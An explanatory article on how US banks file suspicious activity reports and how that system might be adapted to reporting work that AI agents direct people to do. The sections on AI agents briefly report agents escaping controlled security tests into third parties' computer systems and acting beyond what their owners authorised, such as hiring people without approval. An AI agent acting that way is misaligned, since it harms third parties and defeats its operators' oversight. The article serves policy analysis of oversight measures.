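# Suspicious activity reports in banking as a model for reporting work directed by AI

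## What banks report, and why the idea is being applied to AI

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a financial firm must file with the state when it suspects that a transaction involves crime. Most countries require banks to file reports of this kind, mainly to catch money laundering. Since about 2024, officials, companies and researchers have proposed applying parts of this system to artificial intelligence: checks on customers, reports to a central body, and records that investigators can open later. They draw the comparison because an AI system needs people and rented services to do much outside a computer, just as a launderer needs banks.

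### How the duty on banks came about

Money laundering makes the proceeds of crime look lawful. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is the US Treasury bureau that receives and stores suspicious activity reports (SARs), and its *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* describes three steps. In placement, the launderer slips the money into the financial system. In layering, he moves it through a series of accounts and transfers until its origin is hard to trace. In integration, he brings it back as what looks like ordinary wealth.

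Very little of this looks criminal at the time. FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996), the rule that created the present American system, notes that launderers take "apparently lawful steps" such as opening accounts and wiring funds, and that a skilled one splits the money between several banks so that none has the complete picture. The state relies on banks because their staff know what ordinary business looks like. According to FinCEN's *1st Review of the Suspicious Activity Reporting System (SARS)* (1998), bank officials are more likely than government officials to sense that a transaction has no commercial reason.

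The same review describes a theft in October 1997, when an employee of the armoured-car firm Loomis Fargo stole $17 million from a vault in Charlotte, North Carolina. Two days later his associates began paying large sums of cash into several banks. One associate asked how much she could deposit before the bank had to file a form, and said the bank need not worry because the money was not from drugs. A teller filed a SAR. When the same woman took $200,000 to a second bank, it refused her a bank cheque and filed another. The reports gave the FBI a paper trail that helped lead to seven arrests. FinCEN picked the case to show its system at its best, and an informant had also told the FBI about the group's spending. Still, an automatic record of amounts would not include an odd question like hers.

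US reporting rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to identify people making transactions, keep records and file a currency transaction report for every cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it seemed suspicious. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, and Congress passed the Money Laundering Control Act in 1986, according to FinCEN's timeline of the law. The 1986 Act made money laundering a federal crime and banned "structuring", or breaking up transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold.

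Reporting of suspicious activity developed haphazardly alongside cash reporting. From the early 1980s, banks had to send multiple copies of criminal referral forms to their regulators and to law enforcement. The government also encouraged them to tick a "suspicious" box on the cash form. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 1995 that the referral forms went to six regulators and that no central database held them. The tax authority's criminal investigators also received copies but had no guidance on using them, and practice varied among their 35 district offices.

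In the Annunzio-Wylie Act of 1992, Congress gave the Treasury the power to require reports of suspicious transactions, and in 1994 it told the Treasury to name a single recipient for them. A single reporting form took effect on April 1, 1996. FinCEN's press release *Simplified Reporting System Benefits Bankers and Law Enforcement* said bankers expected the form to cut the related paperwork by 80 percent. Some bankers objected to having to report transactions that nobody could tie definitely to wrongdoing, but FinCEN kept that requirement. It argued that laundering consists of lawful-looking acts, so a useful rule has to cover conduct that departs far enough from normal practice to raise a reasonable suspicion. FinCEN had estimated 15,000 reports a year; banks and a few other firms filed 109,887 in the first eighteen months. The duty to report later spread to money-transfer businesses, casinos,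 securities brokers, insurers, mutual funds and mortgage lenders.

Other countries adopted the duty to report largely through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. FATF issued its 40 Recommendations in 1990 and revised them in 1996. According to FinCEN's *FATF Updates Anti-Money Laundering Standards*, the revision made reporting by financial institutions mandatory and extended the offence of laundering to the proceeds of serious crimes other than drug trafficking. Countries had to have a mandatory reporting rule before they could join FATF, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012).

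Under the current Recommendation 20, as reproduced by the Caribbean affiliate CFATF, a firm with reasonable grounds for suspicion "should be required, by law, to report promptly" to the national financial intelligence unit. CFATF's *Recommendation 29* defines that unit as the centre that receives and analyses such reports and passes on the results. The American unit is FinCEN. The FATF cannot legislate, but in the non-binding *Financial Action Task Force Mandate 2012–2020*, states commit themselves to carry out the recommendations and to evaluate one another's compliance. Even so, FATF (2019) counted more than two hundred countries committed through its own membership and nine regional bodies.

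### AI agents, and three cases that look alike

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Agents work for hours or days with minimal guidance, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* (2025). According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), agents built on language models attempt a much wider range of tasks than earlier agents, including software engineering and office support, though with varying reliability, and they interact with online services, people and other agents while doing so.

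AI-directed work is work that a person or service does on instructions written by an AI system, whether or not a human authorised them. It can be legitimate, as when a courier collects a parcel because an AI agent placed the order. An unauthorised agent is an AI agent acting outside what its owner or operator has allowed.

Suppose a freelancer accepts a job through a website to photograph a building, collect a package and send the pictures to an address. An AI system wrote the instructions. The job looks the same to the freelancer in three quite different situations.

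The agent may be doing what its owner wants. In spring 2026 an agent "hired" a content creator in Mexico to release a captive lobster into the sea. The organisers presented this as the AI's own initiative, but human operators supervised the whole process, according to Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, a Romanian report that draws on the technology site Futurism. The operators maintained that the AI had made most of the decisions, including choosing among dozens of applicants.

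A criminal may also be using the agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of the European Union's AI Act, lists as misuses large-scale scams, coordinated disinformation and help in acquiring prohibited materials for making dangerous pathogens. Software gives the instructions, but a person chose the goal, and an investigator would want that person's name.

The remaining possibility is an agent acting against its owner's wishes. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported in August on incidents in which agents escaped controlled security tests and got into the real computer systems of third parties. In such cases, the owner may be the one who most needs to know. Banking law would be a poor guide here, since it forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has filed a report. That ban makes sense when the customer is the suspect, but if the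 customer is a firm that has lost control of its own software, calling the firm may be the fastest remedy.

The records suppliers keep do little to distinguish these cases. Participants at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* concluded that logging and authentication are designed on the assumption that an identifiable human is behind each action online, and that agents working across several tools and organisations can hide who that human is. They warned of a growing "traceability crisis".

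It can also be unclear whether an agent is acting with authorisation. Semafor relayed the story of an agent that was helping to run a convention, found that beer was low and paid a person to deliver more. The organisers may have told it to keep supplies up, or nobody may have imagined that it would hire anyone. Whether the purchase was authorised depends on how broadly they had worded their instructions, which the person delivering the beer has no way to read.

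### Why suppliers might notice

Where bank reporting works, it works because criminals cannot avoid the banks. Transparency International France's *Connecting the Dots* (2026) argues that corrupt people ultimately depend on the financial system, so financial intelligence units can find corruption that is otherwise hard to detect. Similarly, AI agents largely cannot act in the physical world, so they pay people to act for them through marketplaces such as the start-up RentAHuman. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, which summarises a paper by Joshua Krook of the University of Antwerp, an agent that hires a contractor gains the use of everything that person can do, including driving, lifting, entering a building, handing over an object and watching a room.

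Banks are badly placed to notice when an AI is directing work. Anti-money-laundering rules assume that a human holds the account, and *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of AI agents in commerce, asks who the customer is when an agent controls a payment account or digital wallet. The customer might be whoever deployed the agent or the company that supplied the model. If the agent spends from its owner's account, the bank has a record of an ordinary payment to a job website but not the text of the task, which the website holds.

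The parallel with banking has limits. A freelancer has one job and perhaps one conversation to go on, while a bank has known many of its customers for years. An agent that does harm entirely on computers doesn't need to hire anyone, and a job platform would probably have had nothing to report about the incidents that Axios described. *Regulating AI Agents* also warns that someone can turn an agent to harmful ends through a sequence of tasks that each look benign. FinCEN complained of a very similar problem in 1996, when launderers were dividing money among several banks, and the United States responded by putting every bank's reports into one database. If that reasoning carries over, reports from scattered suppliers are of limited use unless somebody compares them.

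Four kinds of supplier could file reports. Job platforms hold the task descriptions, the accounts that posted them, and sometimes a sign that software did the posting. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that 99 of the 303 RentAHuman postings they examined came through programmatic channels. Freelancers know what the place and the package look like. Cloud providers know who pays and how much computing they use, but often not what for. AI developers can have the most direct view of the agent's instructions when they run the model on their own machines, but may know nothing when someone else runs a copy.

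### What is law, what is proposed, and what a designer must settle

Banks are required by law to report suspicious activity, and the requirement is enforced through audits and penalties. A duty to report work directed by AI is only an idea, pieced together from proposals that each cover part of it.

The closest parallel to bank reporting is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), cloud companies would verify their foreign customers and report those who train very large AI models. The rule would not cover the jobs that AI agents assign after the models are trained.

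In August 2026 technology companies proposed SAFE, a scheme for reporting incidents in which agents break out of their limits. Justin Boitano of the chipmaker Nvidia told Axios that it was modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation safety, with the "harness", the software that surrounds an agent and records everything it does, serving as the flight recorder. These reports concern incidents that have already happened, whereas a bank files a SAR on something it only suspects. An article in AI Frontiers proposes that agents carry profiles linking them to the person or firm they act for. A neutral third party would hold the private details and release them only through legal process if the agent caused harm, an arrangement that would need no new legislation. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes a hotline that encourages agents to report rogue agents. None of these schemes, as described,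 would oblige a job platform or a freelancer to report a suspicious task.

Anyone designing the missing reporting duty would first have to decide what triggers a report. Applying a fixed threshold, such as $10,000 in cash, takes no judgement, but deciding whether something is suspicious takes a good deal. A designer can also leave out whole activities. FinCEN did this in 1996 with the use of safe deposit boxes, because it judged that laundering through a box alone was too rare to justify changing every bank's practice.

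What triggers a report limits who can usefully be required to make it, because people can report only what they can observe. A reporting system also needs a recipient. American banks had been reporting suspicions to the government for more than a decade before Congress called for a single place to send them. The AI proposals variously suggest a government department, a scheme designed by companies, or a neutral holder of records.

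The United States set up its system of suspicious activity reports (SARs) before working out how to measure its success. When FinCEN reviewed the system after two years, the tax authority's investigators credited the reports with 16 seizures in New Jersey but had not yet tracked which of their cases came from SARs alone. The Customs Service said the reports had started or strengthened many investigations, but it was still looking for ways to count them.

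## How a bank decides to file a report

American banks decide which customers to report, but a regulation sets the standard of suspicion, the dollar thresholds and the deadlines. In an invented case that requires judgement, Marta Lind, a dental receptionist, has had a checking account at a mid-sized American bank for six years, which she uses to receive her salary and pay her rent. Over nine days in February she deposits $9,200, $8,900, $9,400 and $9,500 in cash at three branches, and on 28 February she wires $36,000 to a trading company abroad.

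FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), a notice on the cost of reporting, divides the bank's work into six stages. The bank runs a monitoring system, reviews the alerts, turns some of them into cases, decides whether to report each case, records its reasons when it decides not to, and files reports on the rest. Banks do not have to organise themselves this way, and in a small bank one person may do several of these jobs.

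### From alert to case

On 2 March the bank's software flags Lind's account, because a manager has set a filter for repeated cash deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners work from, gives that range as an example. A filter only for deposits of more than $10,000 in a day would have missed her, and FFIEC warns banks about that gap. More elaborate systems compare customers with their own past or with similar customers. Comparing a customer only with its own past can mislead. A check-cashing shop needs cash to pay its customers, so regular large cash deposits are odd even if the shop has made them for years.

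The software only picks out patterns, so the important decision is the managers' earlier choice of settings. Filters that are too wide waste analysts' time, while filters that are too narrow let launderers go undetected. Most of the harm from missed laundering falls on the public, because a bank does not necessarily lose anything when a customer launders money through it. Examiners put some of the risk back on the bank by checking whether managers can justify the settings. FFIEC tells examiners that a bank should not tailor the number of alerts solely to the staff it has. Examiners also accept that no bank can catch everything.

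An analyst must decide whether the alert is a false positive or the start of a case. He looks at Lind's occupation, her past statements and online information about her. A house sale, an inheritance or a gift would explain a sudden large sum. According to a teller's note, Lind said the cash came from her brother's car business, but the analyst can find no such business, so he opens a case. If he had cleared the alert by mistake, the bank would have failed to file a required report, and probably nobody outside the bank would have known unless an examiner checked that alert. Opening a case needlessly would have taken some staff time but would not, so far, have affected Lind.

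Many cases don't lead to a report. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found that 13 banks, each with more than $50 billion in assets, filed reports on an average of 42 percent of their cases. FinCEN applied that figure to every kind of reporting firm because it had no better data, but it is at most a rough guide for small banks. The figure doesn't cover alerts, which FinCEN could not count.

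The analyst finishes on 20 March and concludes that the deposits are suspicious. The bank then has 30 calendar days to file, until 19 April. The regulation counts from the "initial detection" of facts that may justify a report. FFIEC tells examiners that this period starts only when the bank has carried out an appropriate review and found the activity suspicious, not when the software flags it. The bank must finish this review in a reasonable time, which varies with the facts. If it has not identified a suspect, it may take up to 30 more days to look for one, for a maximum of 60 days in all.

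On this timetable, the bank could meet every deadline and the report could still reach FinCEN seven weeks after the money left the country. For anything that needs immediate attention, such as laundering still in progress, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once, usually the local office of the FBI or of the tax authority's criminal investigators.

### The decision to file

The analyst's findings go to an officer or a committee with the final say. The test they apply is in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the government's online copy of the regulation. A bank must report a transaction that anyone conducts or attempts through it if the sum is at least $5,000, counting related transactions together, and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

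- The transaction involves money from illegal activity, or someone intends it to disguise such money, as part of a plan to break or evade federal law or to avoid a reporting requirement.
- Its design is to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act.
- It has no business or apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort of transaction this customer would normally make, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the available facts.

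"Has reason to suspect" is broader than "knows" or "suspects". It covers a bank whose staff had the facts but drew no conclusion from them, so a bank cannot avoid the duty to report by failing to think about what it knows.

Lind's deposits total $37,000, well over the threshold. The second ground fits best, since each deposit fell just short of the $10,000 above which the bank would have had to file a cash report. If she split the cash to avoid that report, she committed structuring, a crime wherever the money came from. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) confirmed that sums close to $10,000 don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report, but Lind also used three branches over nine days and gave a story that the bank could not verify. The third ground fits too, because receptionists don't normally handle this much cash.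 The committee has no evidence that the money came from crime, but it doesn't need any, because FFIEC leaves proving the underlying offence to law enforcement.

Banks' own regulators also require reports of certain crimes. A bank must report a crime by an insider whatever the amount, other crimes of at least $5,000 if it can identify a suspect, and those of at least $25,000 even if it cannot.

The rule is different for money services businesses, such as firms that send money abroad for walk-in customers. eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions* sets a general threshold of $2,000, or $5,000 when an issuer finds the pattern only by reviewing records of cleared money orders or traveller's cheques. The deadline is 30 days, with no extension for finding a suspect. The rule has no ground for reporting transactions that are merely unusual for the customer, presumably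 because such a business may see a customer only once. Instead, it has a ground for reporting use of the business to facilitate crime. When several of these businesses handle the same transaction, each must see that it is reported, but one report containing all the relevant facts is enough. A freelancer or a job platform with a new client is in a position much closer to that of a money-transfer business than to that of Lind's bank.

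If the committee files on an innocent woman, her name goes into a government database and nobody is allowed to tell her. If it wrongly decides not to file, investigators lose a lead and the bank may have broken the law. FFIEC reduces the bank's risk by calling the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and telling examiners to look at the bank's process. Examiners should not criticise a bank that followed a sound process and decided against filing, unless the failure to file was significant or there are signs of bad faith. The bank can still be penalised, and a proposed 2026 rule that would limit some enforcement against banks would not cover failures to file SARs, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program* (2026).

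In its 2020 notice, FinCEN estimated that a bank takes 20 minutes to consider whether a case warrants a report and 25 minutes to document a decision not to file. Regulators have since confirmed that this documentation is optional.

### The report and the account

The committee decides to file. The form has boxes for the type of activity, fields for the people involved, and space for a narrative, the only part that explains the suspicion. The narrative about Lind would give the dates, branches and amounts, her stated occupation, her remark about her brother, the failed search for his business, and the destination of the wire. The bank can attach a spreadsheet of transactions, but FFIEC warns that the narrative cannot just refer the reader to it. According to FinCEN, about 44 percent of the SARs filed in 2019 had narratives of half a page or less. If the narrative is muddled, whoever opens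 the report later may not see why the bank was worried.

Estimates of how long a report takes vary widely. In 2024 FinCEN put the average at 1.98 hours. A commenter who had surveyed 15 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets, put it at 21.41 hours. FinCEN answered that the survey included no small or medium-sized banks and did not break its total down by task. But FinCEN's own figure leaves out the time spent running the software, reviewing alerts and building cases.

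After filing, the bank must keep a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years. Investigators and bank examiners can ask for those documents without a subpoena, so the report can be short.

Filing a report does not freeze the account, and the regulation does not require the bank to close it. FFIEC leaves that choice to the bank's own standards, and expects it to have criteria for escalating repeated reports on the same customer. Closing Lind's account would protect the bank, but it could cut off an innocent customer without a proper explanation, or might warn a guilty one. Keeping the account open lets investigators watch it, but also lets more money through. A law enforcement agency can ask the bank to keep an account open, and FFIEC advises the bank to get the request in writing, with its purpose and duration. U.S. Code (2020) lists a separate safe harbour for banks that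 receive such "keep open directives". If Lind goes on depositing cash, the bank can file follow-up reports.

### Immunity, secrecy and sharing

Without legal protection, a bank that reported Lind could face a lawsuit for breaching her privacy or her contract. Congress removed most of that risk with a safe harbour. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *Compliance, exemptions, and summons authority*, a financial institution and its staff are not liable "to any person" under federal law, state law or a contract for reporting a possible violation of law, or for failing to tell the person they reported. The protection covers voluntary reports below the dollar thresholds as well as required ones, so a bank in doubt runs little legal risk by filing.

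The safe harbour gives no immunity against civil or criminal action by the government, so a bank that helped Lind launder money could still be prosecuted if it reported her. Courts also disagree about how far the protection reaches, according to Money Laundering Watch's *Just How Safe Is the SAR Safe Harbor Provision* (2018). Willkie's *Safe Harbor Provision* notes that some courts have required the bank to have acted in good faith, although the statute doesn't mention good faith. A large bank can afford to argue the point in court, but a freelancer would want to know before reporting a client whether the safe harbour applied.

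Secrecy protects the investigation and the person who reported. No one at the bank may tell Lind that it has reported her, or reveal anything that would let her work it out. The ban extends to former employees, contractors and government officials who know of the report. If Lind sued and her lawyers subpoenaed the report, the bank would have to refuse and inform FinCEN. FFIEC also tells banks not to disclose that no report exists, because if a bank freely answered "no", its refusal to answer in other cases would suggest that it had filed one.

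The ban covers the report and its existence, while the underlying facts are less restricted. A bank may give another financial firm the facts and documents behind a report so that the two can prepare a joint report. It may share the SAR itself within its corporate group for certain purposes, as long as nobody involved in the transaction finds out. A bank must normally tell its board that it has filed SARs, but it should not notify a director or president who is the subject of one. An AI developer reporting on its own system would face a similar conflict more often than a bank does.

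Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, the counter-terrorism law of 2001, lets financial institutions share information about people they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. A firm must first notify FinCEN that it is taking part and check that the other firm has done the same. The law then protects both from lawsuits over what they share. Lind's bank could ask a second bank whether its customers had also been wiring cash deposits to the same trading company. The second bank could decline to answer, and neither bank would be allowed to mention a SAR. Such a request can prompt the second bank to look at its own accounts, and FFIEC lists these requests among the sources of alerts.

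Firms seldom go on to report together, and joint filings made up less than 1 percent of the total in FinCEN's 2020 notice. Section 314(b) also covers only financial institutions and their associations, so a job platform and a cloud company would need some other legal basis to compare suspicions about the same AI agent.

### Cash reports need no judgement

If a car dealer deposits $14,000 in cash from a day's sales, the bank must file a currency transaction report, whether or not the deposit seems suspicious. The $10,000 threshold applies to the total cash deposited, or the total withdrawn, by or for one person in one business day. FinCEN contrasts these "objective criteria" with the research and subjective analysis that a SAR may need. The main risk of error in a currency transaction report is clerical, and filing one doesn't mean the bank suspects the dealer of anything.

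A fixed reporting threshold is easy to follow, but anyone who knows it can stay under it, as Lind appears to have done. Detecting such structuring takes judgement, which the cash report was meant to make unnecessary. The two reports depend on each other, because the fixed threshold pushes people who want to hide into odd behaviour and the duty to report suspicion gives banks a reason to notice it. A fixed trigger for AI-directed work, such as a report on every task that software posts, would probably lead people with something to hide to route tasks through a human's account, and spotting that would also take judgement.

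### The British pause

An American SAR usually records something that has already happened, but in the United Kingdom a firm can ask before it acts. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank that moves money it suspects to be criminal may commit a money-laundering offence. It has a defence if it reports its suspicion and gets consent before moving the money. The request goes to the National Crime Agency, which runs the UK's financial intelligence unit, and practitioners call it a request for a defence against money laundering.

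The Act gives the authorities seven working days to refuse consent, starting with the first working day after the report. If they don't answer in that time, the bank can treat this as consent. If they refuse, the bank must wait a further 31 days while investigators try to obtain a court order over the money, and a court can extend that period. If Lind had banked in London and someone had become suspicious on the day of the wire, the $36,000 might still have been in her account when an investigator read the report.

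A mistaken report in the United States leaves a hidden entry in a database, but a mistaken request in Britain can hold up an innocent person's house purchase, and the bank may be unable to explain why. The British state also has to employ enough people to answer requests in time, because a request it doesn't answer by the deadline counts as permission.

A pause could matter more for AI agents than for launderers, since an agent can finish a series of tasks in hours. But it works only if the firm becomes suspicious before it acts and controls something the agent needs, such as a payment, a delivery or rented computing power. Seven working days would also be far too long for most of this work. A courier hired to collect a parcel this afternoon would lose the job, and the agent could hire someone else. A pause for AI-directed work would need an answer within hours and some way to stop the same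 order going to another supplier. British banks face a milder form of the delay problem, and a customer with accounts elsewhere can try the same transaction through another bank.

### What a copy would need

A reporting duty for the suppliers of AI-directed work, if built on the banking model, would need:

- a defined class of reporters, and an authority that examines how they reach their decisions;
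- a standard of suspicion that reporters can apply to the facts they have, without having to prove a crime or find out who is behind the agent;
- a way to leave out trivial cases that doesn't depend on money, since a task that pays $40 may matter more than one that pays $5,000;
- a deadline that starts when the reporter becomes suspicious, with a faster channel for anything still under way;
- a duty to keep the task description, messages and account details for a fixed period, so that the report itself can be short;
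- immunity from lawsuits that a freelancer can rely on without a lawyer, including for refusing or abandoning the job;
- secrecy towards suspects, with an exception that lets the reporter warn an owner who has lost control of an agent;
- legal cover for platforms, cloud providers and developers to compare what they have seen, and a rule that one full report will do when several of them handle the same task;
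- guidance on whether to go on serving the account after a report;
- if the duty includes a pause, a time limit for the authorities and a decision on what their silence means.

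## How many reports are filed and what they produce

American financial firms filed about 4.8 million SARs in the year to September 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, up from 20.5 million. Firms filed about 13,000 SARs a day, about 65 times the rate in the first eighteen months of the single form.

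The number of reports filed is much easier to find than what the state gets from them. Investigators publish high percentages and banks publish low ones, but both can be right because they measure different things.

### Why published totals differ

*Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*, from the accounting and consulting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower total of just over 4.1 million for calendar 2025, almost 8 percent more than in 2024. The fiscal and calendar years share nine months, so the different periods are unlikely to explain the gap of 700,000.

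Follow-up reports, which banks file under the original report's identification number, probably explain the gap between the count of 4.1 million reports and FinCEN's figure of 4.8 million. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, an article for Thomson Reuters, estimates that follow-ups make up roughly 15 percent of all filings and explains that the 4.1 million excludes them. If 4.1 million is the other 85 percent, the full total is about 4.8 million. Butler believes that every total FinCEN publishes omits follow-ups, but that is hard to reconcile with the 4.8 million. If she were right, the number of original reports would have fallen by 700,000 between two largely overlapping periods, in a year she describes as steady.

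The two counts also show different growth in filings, about 8 percent on the calendar-year count and about 2 percent on FinCEN's.

A small number of firms file most of the reports. Banks and credit unions filed about 2.8 million of the 2025 reports, money services businesses 1.26 million, and insurers 6,000, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* (web edition). FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) attributes about 45 percent of all SARs in fiscal 2024 to the ten largest filers, although some 324,000 firms and other filers were registered to send reports of some kind. Butler notes that the average community bank files less than one SAR a week and the largest banks more than 500 a day. A rise in the national total may therefore mean only that one very large bank has changed its filters. A scheme for AI-directed work would have the same problem if most reports came from two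 or three job platforms.

Other countries' totals are smaller, and differences in the law make them hard to compare. The UK's National Crime Agency received roughly 870,000 reports in the year to March 2024, including firms' requests for consent to move money. Germany's financial intelligence unit received about 266,000 in 2024. That is about 13 reports per thousand people in the UK and 3 in Germany, compared with 14 in the United States.

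The EU does not appear to publish an up-to-date total. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted almost a million reports for 2014, when Britain was still a member, and found that Britain and the Netherlands received about two-thirds of them. Dutch firms must report "unusual" transactions, sometimes because they meet fixed criteria, and the Dutch financial intelligence unit then decides which are suspicious. The Dutch total therefore includes transactions that a German bank might have reviewed and decided not to report.

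### Two kinds of yield

The yield of a reporting system is the share of reports that lead to a stated result. Banks tend to measure it by how often their reports get a response. In *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 Bank Policy Institute survey, 19 large American banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs in 2017. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. For currency transaction reports, the average was 0.44 percent.

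If the median held for all 19 banks, 10,000 alerts would have produced 400 SARs and 16 inquiries. The banks' anti-laundering work as a whole employed more than 14,000 people and cost about $2.4 billion a year.

The survey comes from a trade group that considers the rules outdated, and it leaves out banks that kept no record of inquiries. It also probably understates how often investigators use the reports. An investigator who finds a SAR in FinCEN's database and needs nothing more has no reason to call the bank, so the bank never learns that anyone read it. A report may also become useful years after the bank has stopped counting. The other 96 percent may therefore include reports that investigators read or that concerned real crimes. But an inquiry is a modest result, since it may lead nowhere.

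Europol used a stronger test in a 2017 study and found that investigators followed up only about a tenth of reports. The figure combines national systems that define a report differently, but Europol is a police body and has no reason to understate the reports' value.

Investigators usually start from their own cases and search earlier reports for links. Nearly 15.4 percent of the FBI's active investigations in fiscal 2023 had a direct link to a SAR or a currency transaction report, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024). The share was 33.8 percent for complex financial crime and 14.8 percent for international terrorism. FinCEN's review for 2025 gives shares of 15 to 48 percent for five FBI programmes but no overall figure.

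The highest figures come from the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 79.7 percent of the investigations they opened had a main subject with at least one SAR. FinCEN describes the same figure as a share of only the investigations that had any bank filing, which would make it about 71 percent of the total. In its press release, the IRS, which collected the numbers, applies the 79.7 percent to all investigations.

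| Who counted | Counted out of | Result counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute (2017 filings) | SARs from banks that track inquiries | Law enforcement made a follow-up inquiry | Median 4% |
| Europol (2017 study) | Reports received in EU countries | Investigators took the report further | About 10% |
| FinCEN (fiscal 2023) | Active FBI investigations | Direct link to a SAR or cash report | 15.4% |
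| IRS (fiscal 2025) | All investigations opened by the IRS's criminal investigators | Main subject had a SAR | 79.7% |
| IRS (fiscal 2025) | All investigations opened by the IRS's criminal investigators | Investigation began with a bank filing | 11.7% |

### How 4 percent and 80 percent can both be true

Suppose that a country's firms file 100,000 reports a year, each about a different person, and that its police open 5,000 investigations. If the main suspect has a report on file in 4,000 of those investigations, then reports feature in 80 percent of investigations, even though only 4 percent of all reports feature in one.

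The general relation is:

share of reports used = (investigations × share of them with a report × reports per investigation) ÷ reports filed

Suppose firms then file 200,000 reports and the extra ones are worthless. The banker's figure drops to 2 percent. The minister's figure does not fall, and may rise, because some of the extra reports will happen to name people the police were already investigating. If firms reported every adult in the country, every investigation would have a report on file. The share of investigations with a report therefore cannot show whether firms are filing too many.

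The share of reports used also depends on how many reports each investigation draws on. If each of the 4,000 investigations drew on five reports instead of one, the share would be 20 percent. In the 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's 2025 awards, investigators had reviewed 16,172 reports, or about 440 per case. Award nominees are not typical cases, but they suggest that counting one report per case understates the share used.

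In fiscal 2023, subjects in the five listed FBI programmes appeared in 21,927 SARs, about 0.5 percent of the 4.6 million that firms filed. In the same year, the FBI linked 15.4 percent of its active investigations to bank filings. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN Releases Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), by lawyers at Ballard Spahr, gives a lower share, under 0.3 percent, for the FBI and the tax investigators together. The lawyers added FBI subjects to IRS cases and divided by the number of SARs, although one subject may appear in several reports. They warned that the comparison was probably imperfect.

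Nobody appears to have published a newer figure for the share of reports that lead to an inquiry, either in the United States or across the EU. The closest available figure is the FBI's count for fiscal 2025, when its subjects in five programmes appeared in 20,132 SARs, or about 0.4 percent of the total. This count covers only one agency, and it includes reports that named a subject but may have had no effect on the case.

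### Whether a report made a difference

A report on file may have started a case, helped it along or played no part in it. The tax investigators are unusual in separately counting the cases that a report started. Of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent originated from a bank filing, down from 13.9 percent in fiscal 2023. SARs started 89.3 percent of the 2025 investigations that originated from a filing. So about one in ten of all the investigations opened that year began with a SAR, although about eight in ten involved somebody with a SAR on file.

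One investigation in ten is still a substantial contribution, and a report that arrives late can also help by revealing an account the investigators didn't know about. Guy Ficco, who heads the IRS's criminal investigators, called the filings "essential puzzle pieces" in IRS (2026), the press release that accompanied the figures.

People under investigation for financial crime move more money than most people, and in more unusual ways, so many would have a report on file even if the reports were useless. The clearest example is the currency transaction report, a cash report that does not indicate suspicion. In 66.8 percent of the investigations that the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, a main subject had at least one, and the median amount was only about $12,000. A restaurant owner who hides his income will have cash reports because restaurants take cash, but so will an honest owner. Judging how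 much the link between reports and investigations shows about the reports' usefulness would require the share of similar people not under investigation who have a report, which none of these publications gives.

Conviction figures also don't show how much the reports contributed. According to FinCEN, courts convicted 2,795 FBI subjects "tied to BSA Reports" in fiscal 2025, but FinCEN does not estimate how many would have been convicted without the reports. The IRS cites a 98 percent conviction rate for its cases with bank filings in fiscal 2023 to 2025. Since 88.6 percent of the cases it recommended for prosecution had such a filing, that figure largely reflects the agency's usual conviction rate.

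Agencies also point to how often their staff search the database. Authorised users searched it 63.9 million times in fiscal 2025. About 61.4 million of those searches came through federal agencies' own connected systems, and tax investigators searched it in 94 percent of their cases. These figures are good evidence that investigators think the data is worth checking. However, they include searches that found nothing, so they don't measure how often the data helped a case.

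In a 2025 survey of people who use the reports, 92 percent of respondents said the data had supported an existing investigation or examination, and 86 percent said they had used it to open a new one. About 1,400 people responded, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results. Investigators who rely on the reports were presumably more likely to respond.

### What the auditors found

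GAO has repeatedly attributed the lack of better figures to agencies' record-keeping. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that most law enforcement agencies do not collect data on how they use the reports or how the reports affect cases. FinCEN therefore cannot give banks comprehensive feedback on which reports were useful, which is one reason banks keep filing so many.

Congress had tried to deal with this in 2021 by telling the Justice Department to publish yearly statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department asked supplied these statistics. The department told GAO that agencies had trouble using their existing data systems to connect their use of reports to case outcomes. The department's first annual report also left out data from two agencies that did track some uses, because the department had no procedure for following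 up on its requests.

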